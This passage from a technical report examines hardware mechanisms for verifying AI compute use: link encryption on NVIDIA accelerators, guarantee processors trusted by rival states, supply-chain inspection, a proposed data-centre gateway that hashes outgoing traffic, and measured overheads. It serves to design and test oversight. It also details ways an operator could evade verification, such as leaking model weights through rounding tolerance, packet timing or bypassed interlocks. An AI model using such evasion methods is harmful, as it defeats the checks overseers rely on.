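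A 96-bit counter avoids the problem because it would take about 700 billion years to run out at this speed. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes such a counter in NVIDIA's protected mode. Both ends count the messages, and the recipient uses its own count to check each tag. If an attacker records a message and resends it, the check fails because the recipient's count has increased. NVIDIA's software replaces the key before the nonces run out.

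If several recipients share one key, however, a recipient may not receive every message and would lose count, so the sender would have to include the nonce in each message. The recipient would reject any nonce that was not higher than the last one.

A counter must never return to zero while its key is still in use. An owner can cut the power at any time, so the guarantee processor should generate a new session key after every restart. If several encryption engines on one accelerator share a key, each engine also needs its own range of nonces.

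### Authenticating only a random sample

Petrie and Aarne suggest authenticating a random sample of the traffic if the interlock is not powerful enough to encrypt everything. The sender and recipient privately share a key and a random seed, and the seed determines which blocks of data get a genuine tag. For example, the sender could repeatedly skip a random number of blocks between 0 and 2*N*, so that about one block in *N* gets a genuine tag. The other blocks carry fake tags that look the same. The recipient checks only some of the genuine tags, which saves more work and makes it harder for an attacker to use a spare device to find out which blocks are safe to change.

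Suppose the sender gives a genuine tag to one block in 100 and the recipient checks half of these. An attacker who changes a single block has a 99.5% chance of escaping detection, but one who changes 1,000 has only a 0.7% chance. The method could therefore detect an unapproved accelerator that sends gradients, which take up many millions of blocks, but it might miss a short command. Petrie and Aarne would always authenticate important blocks, such as those containing the log of earlier computation.

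The encryption hardware would also have to run constantly, because its power use could otherwise show which blocks get a genuine tag. After detecting a change, the recipient should slow the traffic somewhat unpredictably, so that an attacker can't easily use the slowdown to test which changes the recipient notices.

The main loss is confidentiality. Any person or device with access to the cable can read the data, including accelerators outside the approved group. They couldn't send much back without detection, but they could copy the weights. A fixed set of accelerators therefore needs full encryption. Petrie and Aarne also acknowledge that partial authentication makes the security of any guarantee much harder to analyse.

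### PCIe and NVLink encryption in current accelerators

NVIDIA's accelerators already encrypt some of their links as part of confidential computing. For PCIe, Hopper and Blackwell usually use bounce buffers, which are areas of memory that other devices can read. The driver runs inside a protected virtual machine on the CPU, encrypts the data with AES-GCM and puts it in a bounce buffer. The GPU then fetches the data by DMA and decrypts it into its own protected memory. Asad and Grunseid found that each kernel launch also crosses an encrypted channel.

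Blackwell can instead encrypt the PCIe link in hardware, using a part of the PCIe standard called Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE). This makes the bounce buffers unnecessary, but the CPU has to support it too, and any PCIe switch between the CPU and GPU has to let the encrypted traffic through. The B200 system that Asad and Grunseid tested in 2026 still used bounce buffers.

NVLink encryption came later. *CloakLM* describes it on both Hopper and Blackwell, but according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, Hopper's eight-GPU mode leaves NVLink unencrypted. NVIDIA gives performance as the reason and includes the switches in this mode's attestation. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an independent security study, warns that an attacker at the switches or on the cables may be able to read or change the data.

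| System | CPU–GPU traffic | NVLink traffic | Largest protected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, eight-GPU mode | Encrypted through bounce buffers | Unencrypted | 8 GPUs |
| Blackwell HGX servers | Encrypted through bounce buffers, or with IDE | Encrypted | 8 GPUs |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Encrypted | Encrypted | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs |

When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, NVIDIA had published no details of NVLink encryption for Blackwell. Its release notes for driver version 580 still listed only single-GPU protection for the B200. A user on NVIDIA's developer forum, in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, later confirmed that eight-GPU systems worked with version 590. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* now lists this support for both the B200 and the B300, and Asad and Grunseid independently confirmed through measurements that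 it works on the B200. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA encrypts every bus in the Vera Rubin rack, but Asad and Grunseid did not test that system.

This is good evidence that hardware can encrypt links at NVLink speeds. In all these systems, though, NVIDIA's firmware and driver set up the keys without involving an outside guarantee processor.

### Encryption that shuts the processor out

NVIDIA designed its encryption to defeat devices similar to an interlock. Nertney and Mandakolathur say one of its goals is to stop an interposer on PCIe, a device inserted into the connection, from leaking data or code. The driver and the GPU's firmware agree on a key through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, in which both sides calculate the same secret from messages that don't reveal it to anyone listening. An interlock could relay every message and still not have the key.

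Such an interlock could count bytes, limit bandwidth and cut the connection, but it could not compare a kernel with a list of approved ones, record a hash of the weights or check most of a declared computation. The protected mode also removes other evidence by disabling the performance counters and limiting the server's management controller to basic information about the GPU's health. NVIDIA offers a developer mode that keeps the encryption and allows the counters, but an owner with secrets to protect may not want to use it.

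Moving the interlock to a NIC doesn't avoid the conflict. The protected virtual machine does not trust the NIC, so a careful owner encrypts data before sending it there. The verifier could rely on NVIDIA's attestation instead, but it would again have to trust the manufacturer.

The owner's driver could give the guarantee processor a copy of each session key. The interlock could recalculate the tags with this copy and drop any message whose tag didn't match, so an owner who supplied a false key would normally lose the connection. This may be practical for bounce buffers, because the CPU encrypts that traffic in ordinary software. Asad and Grunseid attached a measuring probe to the decryption routine. Sharing keys would be harder for NVLink and IDE, where hardware does the encryption.

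The key to a link may not be enough to read the data, because the owner's software could encrypt the data a second time before sending it. The interlock would then receive a correctly tagged message containing only random-looking numbers. A guarantee processor could refuse data that it cannot match to a declared computation, so the declaration is needed even when the processor has all the link keys.

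In the long term, it would be better if the accelerator accepted keys only from the guarantee processor. NVIDIA already gives a separate processor a somewhat similar role. StorageReview describes ASTRA, a security system on the BlueField-4, as a single control point for setting up and isolating large AI systems. To use such a control point for guarantees, NVIDIA would have to open it to a processor that other parties can audit. The owner would also have to accept that a successful attack on this processor could expose the whole cluster's traffic.

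### Work that needs no peer

Withholding keys stops only work that needs another device. Asad and Grunseid ran language models with 72 billion and 120 billion parameters on a single B200, using compressed number formats. If the interlocks do the encryption, an owner who bypasses the interlock on the host interface can connect an ordinary CPU and run such a model without any keys. Encryption engines on the accelerator's die could prevent this by requiring a key for the host interface too.

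An owner could deploy a forbidden model by running a copy on each of thousands of accelerators, and the copies would not need to exchange data.

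## Whether owner and verifier can both trust the processor

A guarantee processor that holds the keys to an accelerator's links can read an AI developer's most valuable data and stop the developer's work. The owner fears that the processor will leak secrets, corrupt results or contain a hidden off switch. The verifier fears that the owner will subvert the processor and then present the processor's signed statements as proof of good behaviour. A design for use between rival states has to address both concerns, because each state both owns accelerators and verifies its rival's.

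The owner's fear has already affected the chip trade. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, an NVIDIA accelerator sold in China. According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator claimed that US experts had called NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies mature. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia says its AI chips have no 'kill switches and backdoors'* reports the company's denial. NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, called a built-in kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" that hackers could also exploit.

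*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building many redundant circuits into a chip, each of which would check for a signed licence. The owner would know about these off-switches, but would still depend on whoever issues the licences.

In October 2026, Scripps News carried a report that researchers had shown how compromised control hardware in a data centre can alter an AI model's behaviour. A guarantee processor would be another privileged device for an attacker to target.

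### Domestic oversight, treaty verification and treaty enforcement

How much protection the verifier needs depends on who might cheat and whether they mind being caught. The table follows Petrie and Aarne's threat analysis, except that some entries in the last column are inferred.

| Use | Likely adversary | Resources for cheating | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic oversight | A company, acting covertly | A few trusted employees | A good chance of detecting tampering |
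| Treaty verification | A state, acting covertly | Possibly hundreds of specialists, and a role in designing the device | The same, plus protection against flaws planted in the design |
| Treaty enforcement | A state, acting covertly or overtly | Possibly thousands of specialists | A device that disables the accelerator before anyone can bypass the rules |

A company that cheats has to hide it from potential whistleblowers, which limits how many people can take part. Petrie and Aarne cite Volkswagen's emissions fraud, which involved dozens of employees, as one of the larger known cases. If inspectors choose devices at random, the company must either tamper in ways that are hard to detect or tamper with only a few devices, which it could plausibly report as lost.

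A state has more people and better tools. It may also take part in designing the guarantee processor or its enclosure, and could leave a weakness that only its own engineers know about. In treaty verification it still has to act in secret, because a state that openly refused to comply would not need false evidence.

Enforcement is harder because an adversary can work on the devices openly. If it finds a software flaw, it may be able to free all its accelerators at once. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how a state that escaped this way could keep its rivals restricted by withholding its signature, if changing the rules requires every state to sign. Under an agreement that only provides evidence, the others could abandon their restrictions as soon as they detected the breach. Aarne and Petrie therefore think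 that agreements based on verification would probably be more stable.

Enforcement also increases the risk to the owner. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state could plant a flaw to sabotage another state's accelerators. The flaw could shut them down on a signal, or introduce small errors that slow research without an obvious cause.

### Open designs and inspected chips

The most direct remedy is to publish the guarantee processor's design and compare it with detailed scans of randomly chosen chips. Anyone could look for backdoors in the design, and the scans would show whether the factory had followed it.

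Reviewers can miss a subtle flaw in a published design. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two published encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They suggest having rival states design critical parts together and justify every choice to one another. Joint design seems most useful for the enclosure, since reviewers can check a processor's logic with mathematical proofs but have no comparable method for physical defences.

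For manufacturing, Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors from each bloc watch the factories and that about one finished device in 1,000 undergo extensive testing. The chance of testing at least one compromised device follows the same formula as the chance of catching a false operation by random recomputation. It is 63% if 1,000 devices are compromised, 9.5% if 100 are, and 1% if ten are. Raising the chance to 95% for 100 compromised devices would require testing about 3% of production. Random inspection is therefore a reasonable defence against a large secret training run, but a weak one against the theft of a model, for which a single compromised device may be enough.

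These figures also assume that the test recognises every compromised device. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) survey the available techniques, find that no single one gives sufficient protection, and recommend several layers. One of Aarne and Petrie's layers is to distribute finished devices to customers at random, so that a cheater cannot choose to buy the compromised batch. This works less well against a very large customer, because a state that bought a third of all production would still receive about a third of the compromised devices.

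### FPGAs

An FPGA is harder to sabotage at the factory because its circuits are configured only after manufacture, so a saboteur does not know in advance which part of the chip will do the checking. Petrie and Aarne add that the parties could audit the configuration in public, and that the FPGA's regular structure might make irregularities easier to spot. Different devices could also use different configurations of the same logic, so a malicious circuit aimed at one layout would probably fail in the others.

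Some parts of an FPGA have fixed positions, including the connections where data enters and leaves. That matters for an interlock because all the traffic must cross those connections. The verifier also needs proof that the device is running the published configuration. If the FPGA supplies that proof itself, the verifier has to trust the fixed circuits that produce it, which need inspection just as the circuits in any other chip do.

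### Processors from different makers

Another remedy is to use processors from makers who distrust each other. Aarne and Petrie describe a version in which two rival blocs each build a processor to the same specification. All decisions pass through both processors, and the accelerator locks down if their outputs differ. A backdoor in one processor is then not enough to approve forbidden work. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the pair if they believed the blocs would not collude.

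But either bloc could stop the accelerator by making its own processor disagree, which is the hidden off switch that owners fear. The three-processor majority vote that Petrie and Aarne suggest avoids this, because one processor alone can neither approve work nor stop it. However, it needs three independent makers, and a third may be hard to find in a world with two blocs.

Voting is also a poor defence against leaks. Each processor reads the owner's data, so one compromised processor may be enough to leak it if it can send a signal out. Voting is also harder for tasks that need random numbers, such as generating session keys, because honest processors would produce different outputs unless they used the same numbers.

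Both blocs still have to trust the circuit that compares the outputs and the enclosure around it. Aarne and Petrie suggest placing one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's accelerators, since it would have good reason to make them strong. The blocs would not build guarantee processors for each other, because a bloc could plant a flaw in the licensing system and use it to restrict its rival.

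### Updates that cannot turn against the owner

All these checks apply to the device as it leaves the factory, but a firmware update can change what the device does. Petrie and Aarne propose accepting an update only if it has valid signatures from at least *k* of *n* named parties. If the owner's government is one of the *n* parties but the others can provide *k* signatures without it, they could approve an update that spies on the owner. A veto would prevent that, but it would also let a government block the repair of a flaw it was exploiting.

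Davidad sets a stricter requirement. The owner must be able to trust that the device, whatever firmware is later installed, will not help any outsider read the owner's data (violating its confidentiality) or alter it (violating its integrity). The governing authority controls only availability, meaning which computations may run. It must exercise that control under policies it has disclosed, and it must have no secret way to shut down an owner's service.

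Signatures alone cannot meet this requirement. The limits have to be in hardware, or in code that no update can change. Davidad wants the processor to work behind a data diode that lets new rules in and nothing out. That protects secrets well if the processor only enforces rules, but a verifier who wants evidence needs some information to leave. The processor also handles the accelerator's outgoing traffic, so it could leak secrets by hiding a message in the timing of packets. Meeting Davidad's requirement would therefore mean controlling what the processor can add to that traffic as well as what it officially reports.

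### A gateway without a mutually trusted processor

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a paper from June 2026, tries to avoid the problem by dividing the work among components that only one side has to trust, while the other side can observe what they do. The paper calls the assembly a Secure Gateway Device.

The gateway has to capture everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The owner must not be able to hide much information in that traffic, and the verifier must learn only hashes from it. The gateway also has to fit existing data centres with 100,000 or more accelerators, add little delay and handle millions of packets a second.

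The gateway sits on the data centre's outer network, which links the clusters to the internet and the company's other sites. It is preferably just inside the point where the data centre removes the encryption used on the internet, so it can hash readable data. If the owner also encrypts traffic inside the building, the gateway hashes the encrypted version and the owner keeps the keys for later checks. A large data centre would probably spread the work over many devices, perhaps one for each pod of several thousand accelerators.

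An outgoing packet passes through the following process:

1. In advance, the owner's and the verifier's random number generators each commit to a number and then reveal it. Combining the two gives a shared random value that neither side could choose.
2. A component called an active warden uses these values to overwrite parts of the packet's header where the owner could hide a message, such as port numbers. It keeps a table so that replies still reach the right program.
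3. The warden holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, to remove messages hidden in their timing.
4. The verifier's hash processor hashes the contents of a group of packets and sends the hash to the verifier over a separate optical fibre.
5. A splitter on that fibre gives the owner a copy of the light, so the owner can confirm that only correct hashes leave. A device under the owner's control also evens out the timing of the hashes, and a second splitter lets the verifier's processor check that this device has not changed them.

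A splitter is a passive optical part with no software to subvert, and both sides can also use splitters to check the warden's output. The verifier can later pick a hash and require the owner to send the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the work.

Hashes can still reveal very short messages, because the verifier could hash likely texts until one matched. The paper considers a specialised chip that makes 200 trillion guesses a second. If each token had 1,000 plausible values, the chip could identify almost any sequence of up to six tokens within a month. The gateway should therefore hash at least ten tokens together, or a group of perhaps 100 packets.

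Nobody has built the gateway. The only test was a simulation that ran at about 39 Mb/s in Python, a comparatively slow language. The researchers estimate that 100,000 Hopper GPUs serving text would send out at most 40 GB/s, roughly 8,000 times as much. This gap is less serious because other groups have built wardens that run at 100 Gb/s, and stock exchanges already use FPGA taps to record trades. Storing a year of the outgoing data would take up to 1,260 petabytes. The researchers estimate that the drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre, and expect better data management to cut the volume greatly.

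### What can still get past the gateway

The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. A verifier who reruns a request has to tolerate small rounding differences, and the owner can use that tolerance to encode a message. The paper estimates that the owner could hide 0.1 bits per token this way. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second would leak 40 Mb/s, enough to export a 1-terabyte model in under three days. Exporting the 36 GB of weights from the earlier example, where a model is trained inside one package, would take two hours. These figures assume that the cluster is fully busy and that the owner controls who receives all the answers. Making inference exactly repeatable would close most of this leak, and the paper cites recent progress towards that.

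Faked hardware failures are a much smaller problem. The owner could fake a failure to cut off an answer at a chosen token, but at normal failure rates this would carry only about a kilobit of information a day. The order of packets from different connections could carry far more, so the paper proposes that the warden fix that order and the number of packets per connection.

The gateway does not limit incoming hidden messages, since users' prompts can contain almost anything. It depends on physical monitoring to rule out other routes, such as radio transmitters or signals on the power lines. Even a very slow leak could reveal a yes-or-no answer produced by a large secret computation.

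### The gateway compared with an interlock on each accelerator

The gateway's main advantage is that it handles little traffic. One Rubin GPU can send 1.5 TB/s over NVLink by NVIDIA's reduced specification (originally 1.8 TB/s), more than 35 times the estimated outgoing text traffic of the whole 100,000-GPU data centre. The gateway also needs no access to NVIDIA's proprietary links and no enclosure around each accelerator, but the entire building needs monitoring instead.

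In exchange, the verifier gives up direct evidence of what happens inside. An interlock on every link of an accelerator could check kernels and partial sums and refuse a forbidden job before it started. The gateway's hashes only help the verifier find false declarations afterwards, and a training run that sends nothing out may leave no trace in them. To detect such a run, the verifier would also have to account for the accelerators' time or energy. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a power meter cannot confirm that declared work really ran, but rerunning the work behind the gateway's hashes could confirm it.

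The gateway protects the owner's confidentiality much better, because the owner can inspect everything the verifier receives. It does less to address the owner's fear of an off switch. All traffic passes through the warden, so a sabotaged warden could take the data centre's services offline, although work already inside could continue.

An interlock could use the splitter for its own reports, which would let the owner check that they carry no secrets. The splitter would help less when the interlock blocks work, because an observer could show that a refusal was wrong only after the accelerator had stopped.

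## Bandwidth, latency and power overheads

An interlock on an accelerator's own links has to keep up with far more traffic than a gateway at the edge of a data centre, and it can add overhead in four ways. It has to receive and retransmit every bit. It may have to inspect the traffic, by reading packet headers or comparing the contents with a rule. It may have to encrypt or decrypt the data. The data may also have to wait while the guarantee processor checks whether it is allowed through.

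Commercial parts already receive and resend traffic on PCIe. The simplest is a redriver, which amplifies the electrical signal but cannot read the data. Texas Instruments' *DS320PR1601 32 Gbps 16 Lane PCIe 5.0, CXL 2.0 Linear Redriver* describes one that adds 130 picoseconds of delay. A retimer can read the data because it recovers the bits and sends a fresh copy of the signal. Marvell sells a PCIe 6.0 retimer that handles 16 lanes at full speed and contains a small processor. Retimers are designed to let signals travel further, so an interlock would still need circuits to check the contents.

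The amount of processing needed for inspection depends on how many packets arrive per second. With 256-byte packets, a Rubin GPU can receive about 5.9 billion a second over NVLink, or about six in every cycle of a circuit running at 1 GHz. Over PCIe, one packet would arrive every two cycles. Enough circuits working in parallel could check packet addresses against a short list at either rate. Working out what each packet contributes to a computation would take much longer.

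A guarantee processor also needs memory to hold data while it makes a decision. Holding all of Rubin's incoming NVLink data for 10 microseconds takes a 15 MB buffer, which could fit on a chip, but holding it for a millisecond takes 1.5 GB of memory about as fast as HBM. Slow decisions are therefore practical only for small items such as kernel code and launch commands.

### Sampling the traffic or controlling the keys

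Most of these overheads fall sharply if the guarantee processor doesn't handle every bit. Suppose ordinary circuitry carries all of a Rubin GPU's NVLink traffic and copies one packet in 1,000 to the guarantee processor. The processor then receives 3 GB/s instead of 3 TB/s. Asad and Grunseid found that one core of a server CPU can process up to 13.9 GB/s with AES-GCM, so decrypting the sample would take less than a quarter of a core. If encryption engines on the GPU protect the link, the processor only has to supply 32-byte keys, and all 72 session keys in a rack total about 2.3 KB.

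Neither arrangement can block an individual forbidden message, so enforcing a rule about individual kernels still requires an interlock that handles every bit on any link that can carry kernels.

### How much computing the encryption would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost of encryption by comparing it with the arithmetic that an H100 can do. AES with a 256-bit key puts the data through 14 rounds of about four operations each, which they round to 50 operations a byte. Authentication adds about half as much again, for a total of 75. The H100 can do 1.98 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second, so

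share of the chip's operations = bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

This gives about 3% for NVLink, 11% for HBM and 0.5% for PCIe. Petrie and Aarne's printed formula for PCIe mistakenly repeats the HBM bandwidth of 3,000 GB/s, which would give 11% again. The PCIe bandwidth they quote elsewhere, 128 GB/s, gives the 0.5% they state.

In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) measured 1.57 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision on a B300, a later Blackwell model. The table assumes that eight-bit operations run twice as fast, as they do on the A100, and uses the Blackwell bandwidths given earlier.

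| Traffic to encrypt | H100 bandwidth | Share of an H100 | Blackwell bandwidth | Share of a B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 3.4% | 1.8 TB/s | 4.3% |
| HBM | 3 TB/s | 11% | 8 TB/s | 19% |
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 0.5% | 256 GB/s | 0.6% |

Comparing the H100's published peak speed with the B300's measured speed somewhat exaggerates the increase. Still, the share of computing power needed for encryption has not fallen, because bandwidth has grown about as fast as arithmetic speed or faster. Rubin's links need even more computing power. By the same method, encrypting one Rubin GPU's NVLink traffic would take 11% of an H100, and encrypting its HBM traffic would take 73%.

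### Dedicated encryption circuits

These percentages are a rough guide to energy and chip area, but they understate the overhead of encryption in software. Most of the H100's eight-bit operations come from units that only multiply matrices, and those units are badly suited to the substitutions and bitwise operations in AES.

In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote GPU programs to encrypt and authenticate gradients in software, because NVIDIA had not yet released drivers for protected training on several GPUs. Training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the largest model, a version of GPT-2. That model processed only one text at a time on each GPU, so it did little computation between gradient exchanges. Combining the gradients into fewer, larger messages reduced its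 slowdown to about threefold.

A dedicated circuit can pipeline all 14 rounds of AES-256 and accept a new 16-byte block every clock cycle, so at 1 GHz it encrypts 16 GB/s. Rubin's NVLink would need about 94 of these circuits in each direction, plus circuits for the authentication tags. HBM would need about 1,200.

A reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* describes Blackwell's encryption hardware as working at or near line rate, but Asad and Grunseid measured larger slowdowns on four B200s. Encryption cut the speed of copies between GPUs by 11–12% when the GPUs' copying hardware performed them, and by 18% when their arithmetic units did. Asad and Grunseid state a 10% loss for all-reduce operations, but their reported speeds of 185 GB/s without encryption and 156 GB/s with it amount to a 16% loss.

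Some loss of bandwidth is hard to avoid because security data has to cross the link too. Na, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Secure Multi-GPU Computing with Dynamic and Batched Metadata Management*, identify the tags and counters sent with each transfer as one of the two main sources of overhead in encryption between GPUs. A 16-byte tag adds 6% to a 256-byte packet but only 0.4% to a 4-kilobyte block. Larger blocks therefore use less of the bandwidth for tags, but small messages can't fill them.

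Encryption itself need not add much delay, since the sender can prepare the pseudo-random stream in advance. Petrie and Aarne suggest sending the tag separately, after the data. The recipient would still have to wait for the tag before it could safely act on the data.

### Delays that add up

A delay far too short for a user to notice can still slow a model if thousands of transfers have to take place one after another. Suppose eight GPUs share every layer of a 100-layer model, and each layer needs two all-reduces in a forward pass. As Lee and colleagues explain, a ring all-reduce among *n* GPUs takes *n* − 1 steps to add up the pieces and *n* − 1 more to distribute the totals, so eight GPUs need 14 steps. If interlocks add 200 nanoseconds (ns) to each step, the total is

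100 layers × 2 all-reduces × 14 steps × 200 ns = 0.56 milliseconds

A pass that used to take 10 milliseconds becomes 5.6% longer, if no other work hides the delay.

The 200 ns figure is an assumption. A 2021 IEEE presentation on PCIe 6.0 puts error correction on network links at about 100 ns, so 200 ns would allow for an interlock at each end that corrects errors before passing the data on. PCIe 6.0 was meant to add less than 10 ns to the previous version's delay, including error correction. An interlock with similarly light error correction might stay well below 200 ns, although inspecting the data would use some of the time saved.

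The added delay depends even more on how the GPUs are arranged. A single ring of 72 GPUs would need 142 steps, and the interlocks would add 5.7 milliseconds. If the NVLink switch does the addition, the data only travels to the switch and back, and the interlocks add 0.08 milliseconds. This is another reason to include the switches in the encrypted cluster.

Delays measured on single transfers can also overstate the slowdown of a whole pass. Asad and Grunseid found that a short write from one B200 to another took 14.5 microseconds with confidential computing on and 3.7 with it off. Adding that 10.8-microsecond difference to each of the 2,800 steps in the example would lengthen the pass by 30 milliseconds. Yet when they served a 229-billion-parameter model to one user on eight B200s, it produced a token about every 5.8 milliseconds and was no slower with confidential computing on. Real all-reduce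 software evidently does not incur the extra delay thousands of times in a row.

### When computation hides the delay

An accelerator can hide a transfer by doing other work that does not depend on the result. The delay that remains is

visible delay = communication time − independent computation time

or zero if the computation takes longer. Suppose GPUs exchange gradients for 8 milliseconds while they spend 10 milliseconds on the rest of the backward pass. An interlock that adds 1 millisecond to the exchange has no effect on training time. One that adds 5 milliseconds makes each step 3 milliseconds longer.

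The time spent sending gradients is easy to hide because a GPU can send one layer's gradients while it calculates the next layer's. Partial sums are harder because the next layer needs the total before it can start. Developers can split a batch in two and compute one half while the other half's sums are in transit, but smaller batches use the arithmetic units less efficiently.

In serving, the throughput loss is much smaller for longer answers. With 1,024-token prompts on eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 14.4% for 256-token answers, but only about 3% for 2,048-token answers. During prefill, the GPUs exchange large partial sums and wait for NVLink, so slower links slow the whole computation. Decoding exchanges far less data per step and spends most of its time reading HBM, which hides most of the delay.

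Overlap also requires enough data in transit. At 1.5 TB/s, an extra 200 ns of latency means another 300 KB in transit. Fast links usually let a sender continue only while the receiver has reported free buffer space. If the designers sized those buffers for a short cable, the sender would sometimes have to pause. An interlock could avoid this by accepting the data into its own buffer.

### Power for receiving and resending

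The power needed to relay traffic is the bit rate multiplied by the energy per bit. For 200 Gb/s lanes, *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* (Kohli and Teissier, 2026) gives 3.5 picojoules (pJ) per bit to get a signal from a processor to the edge of its board, and 5 pJ per bit for a complete copper link of up to a metre. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025) also assumes 5 pJ per bit for the circuits that drive such a link, having found estimates of 4.5 to 6 pJ per bit for 100 Gb/s lanes.

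A separate interlock turns one link into two, so it adds roughly the energy of a second link. Rubin's NVLink carries up to 24 trillion bits a second in both directions together:

24 × 10¹² bits per second × 5 × 10⁻¹² joules per bit = 120 watts

The processors would add about 120 watts per Rubin GPU, or 8.6 kilowatts for a rack of 72. For Blackwell, the same calculation gives 72 watts, or 6% of the 1,200 watts that a B200 can dissipate. A simpler device might use less. Kohli and Teissier estimate that retiming a signal in a 3-metre copper cable takes an extra 1.1 pJ a bit, which would be 26 watts for Rubin. With pluggable optical modules, which use 13.5 pJ a bit for the whole link, the figure would be 324 watts. None of these figures includes inspection or encryption.

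PCIe needs much less power, about 10 watts for 256 GB/s. The Texas Instruments redriver provides a rough check on this figure, since it uses 164 milliwatts per 32 Gb/s channel, which is also about 5 pJ a bit. An interlock built into a NIC needs almost no extra power for relaying, because the NIC already receives and resends everything.

### Slowdowns measured with confidential computing

With no interlock to test, the closest measurements come from confidential computing. The results vary widely, even on the same chip.

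*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports an overhead below 7% on the H100 for most typical requests to language models, and almost none for larger models and longer texts. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports throughput losses, at a fixed rate of requests, of 17.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 21.1% for a 30-billion-parameter one, but these are percentages of the lower, protected throughput. As a share of normal throughput, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%. With protection on, the larger model also reached its maximum throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40, so an operator who tested only at low load could buy too few accelerators.

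The overhead is much larger when models are moved in and out of memory. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) found in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* that an H100 that kept swapping models had 45–70% higher throughput without protection, which means that protection reduced throughput by 31–41%.

| Accelerators | Workload | Effect of confidential computing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
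| 1 H100 | Typical language-model requests | Below 7% | Zhu and colleagues |
| 1 H100 | Two models at fixed request rates | 15–17.5% less throughput | Wang and colleagues |
| 1 H100 | Frequent model swapping | 31–41% less throughput | Martínez Ibarra and colleagues |
| 1 B300 | Light, steady demand | 1% less throughput | Yin and Wang |
| 1 B300 | Heavy decoding | 13–28% less throughput | Yin and Wang |
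| 1 B300 | Returning a saved KV cache to the GPU | First token after 935 ms instead of 405 | Yin and Wang |
| 1 B200 | Small model, standard software | 34–39% less throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| 1 B200 | 72-billion-parameter model, adapted software | Usually under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300 server | 397-billion-parameter model, adapted software | 1–7.5% less throughput | NVIDIA |
| 8 B200s | Training | Steps 11–24% longer | Asad and Grunseid |

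NVIDIA's figures come from its tests of its own product, but Asad and Grunseid's independent results for adapted software are similar. Yin and Wang ran most tests only once, so the large differences they measured are more reliable than the small ones.

Confidential computing hardly slows calculation inside the GPU. Yin and Wang's B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed, and Jog (2025) found that most kernels took about as long as before, though launching and queuing them took longer. On a single GPU, nearly all the loss comes from communication with the CPU. On Asad and Grunseid's B200, each kernel launch took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In a test with about 181 launches per decoding step, confidential computing made each step 2.4 times as long. When they recorded the whole step as a CUDA graph, which the CPU can start with one command, the step was only 4% longer.

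Yin and Wang ruled out launches as the cause in their tests and traced the loss to small copies from the CPU to the GPU, some of which took 44 times as long with confidential computing on. The software normally saves time by overlapping such copies with other work, but in this mode the copies ran one at a time, and trying to overlap them added more time than it saved. Turning off the overlapping raised throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens a second, compared with 4,522 on an unprotected GPU.

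### Applying these results to an external device

The NVLink measurements are encouraging for a guarantee processor that only controls keys, because dedicated circuits in the GPU would still do the encryption. An external interlock would add overhead that the measurements don't include, from putting a second device on the link, inspecting the data and waiting for a decision. It would probably add encryption overhead too if it protected the data before sending it on.

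The host-interface results may overstate the overhead of an interlock. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, the software encryption used only about one CPU core at a time for each GPU. That limits transfers to roughly 10 GB/s, while Yin and Wang measured 55 GB/s without protection. Some of the overhead comes from the GPU's own access restrictions, which on Hopper let only the DMA engines carry a program's data out of protected memory, according to ACM Queue. An interlock outside the package would need neither the software encryption nor these restrictions.

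The results suggest that an interlock on the host interface should keep many transfers in progress at once and avoid adding a fixed delay to each small one. CUDA graphs would help, since the processor could check a whole sequence of kernels when it first arrives and later approve a single launch. The interlock also has to get faster with each GPU generation. The same software that lost about 10% on a slower Blackwell card, the RTX Pro 6000, lost about 26% on a B300, because the faster GPU finished its work sooner while the link delays stayed much the same.

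Confidential computing can create a bottleneck for NIC-based designs. Asad and Grunseid report that on the B200 it blocks all direct transfers between a NIC and GPU memory, so the NIC cannot read HBM by DMA. Data has to go through the CPU's encrypted channel at about 10 GB/s, compared with the 100 GB/s that an 800 Gb/s NIC can carry in each direction. A newer standard, TDISP, would let a protected system accept a NIC as a trusted device and restore the direct route, but the hardware and drivers Asad and Grunseid tested did not yet support it.

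### Which functions look feasible on each link

The power figures in the table are for a separate relay that uses 5 pJ per bit, running at a Rubin GPU's peak bandwidth. The other columns are judgements based on the estimates and measurements above.

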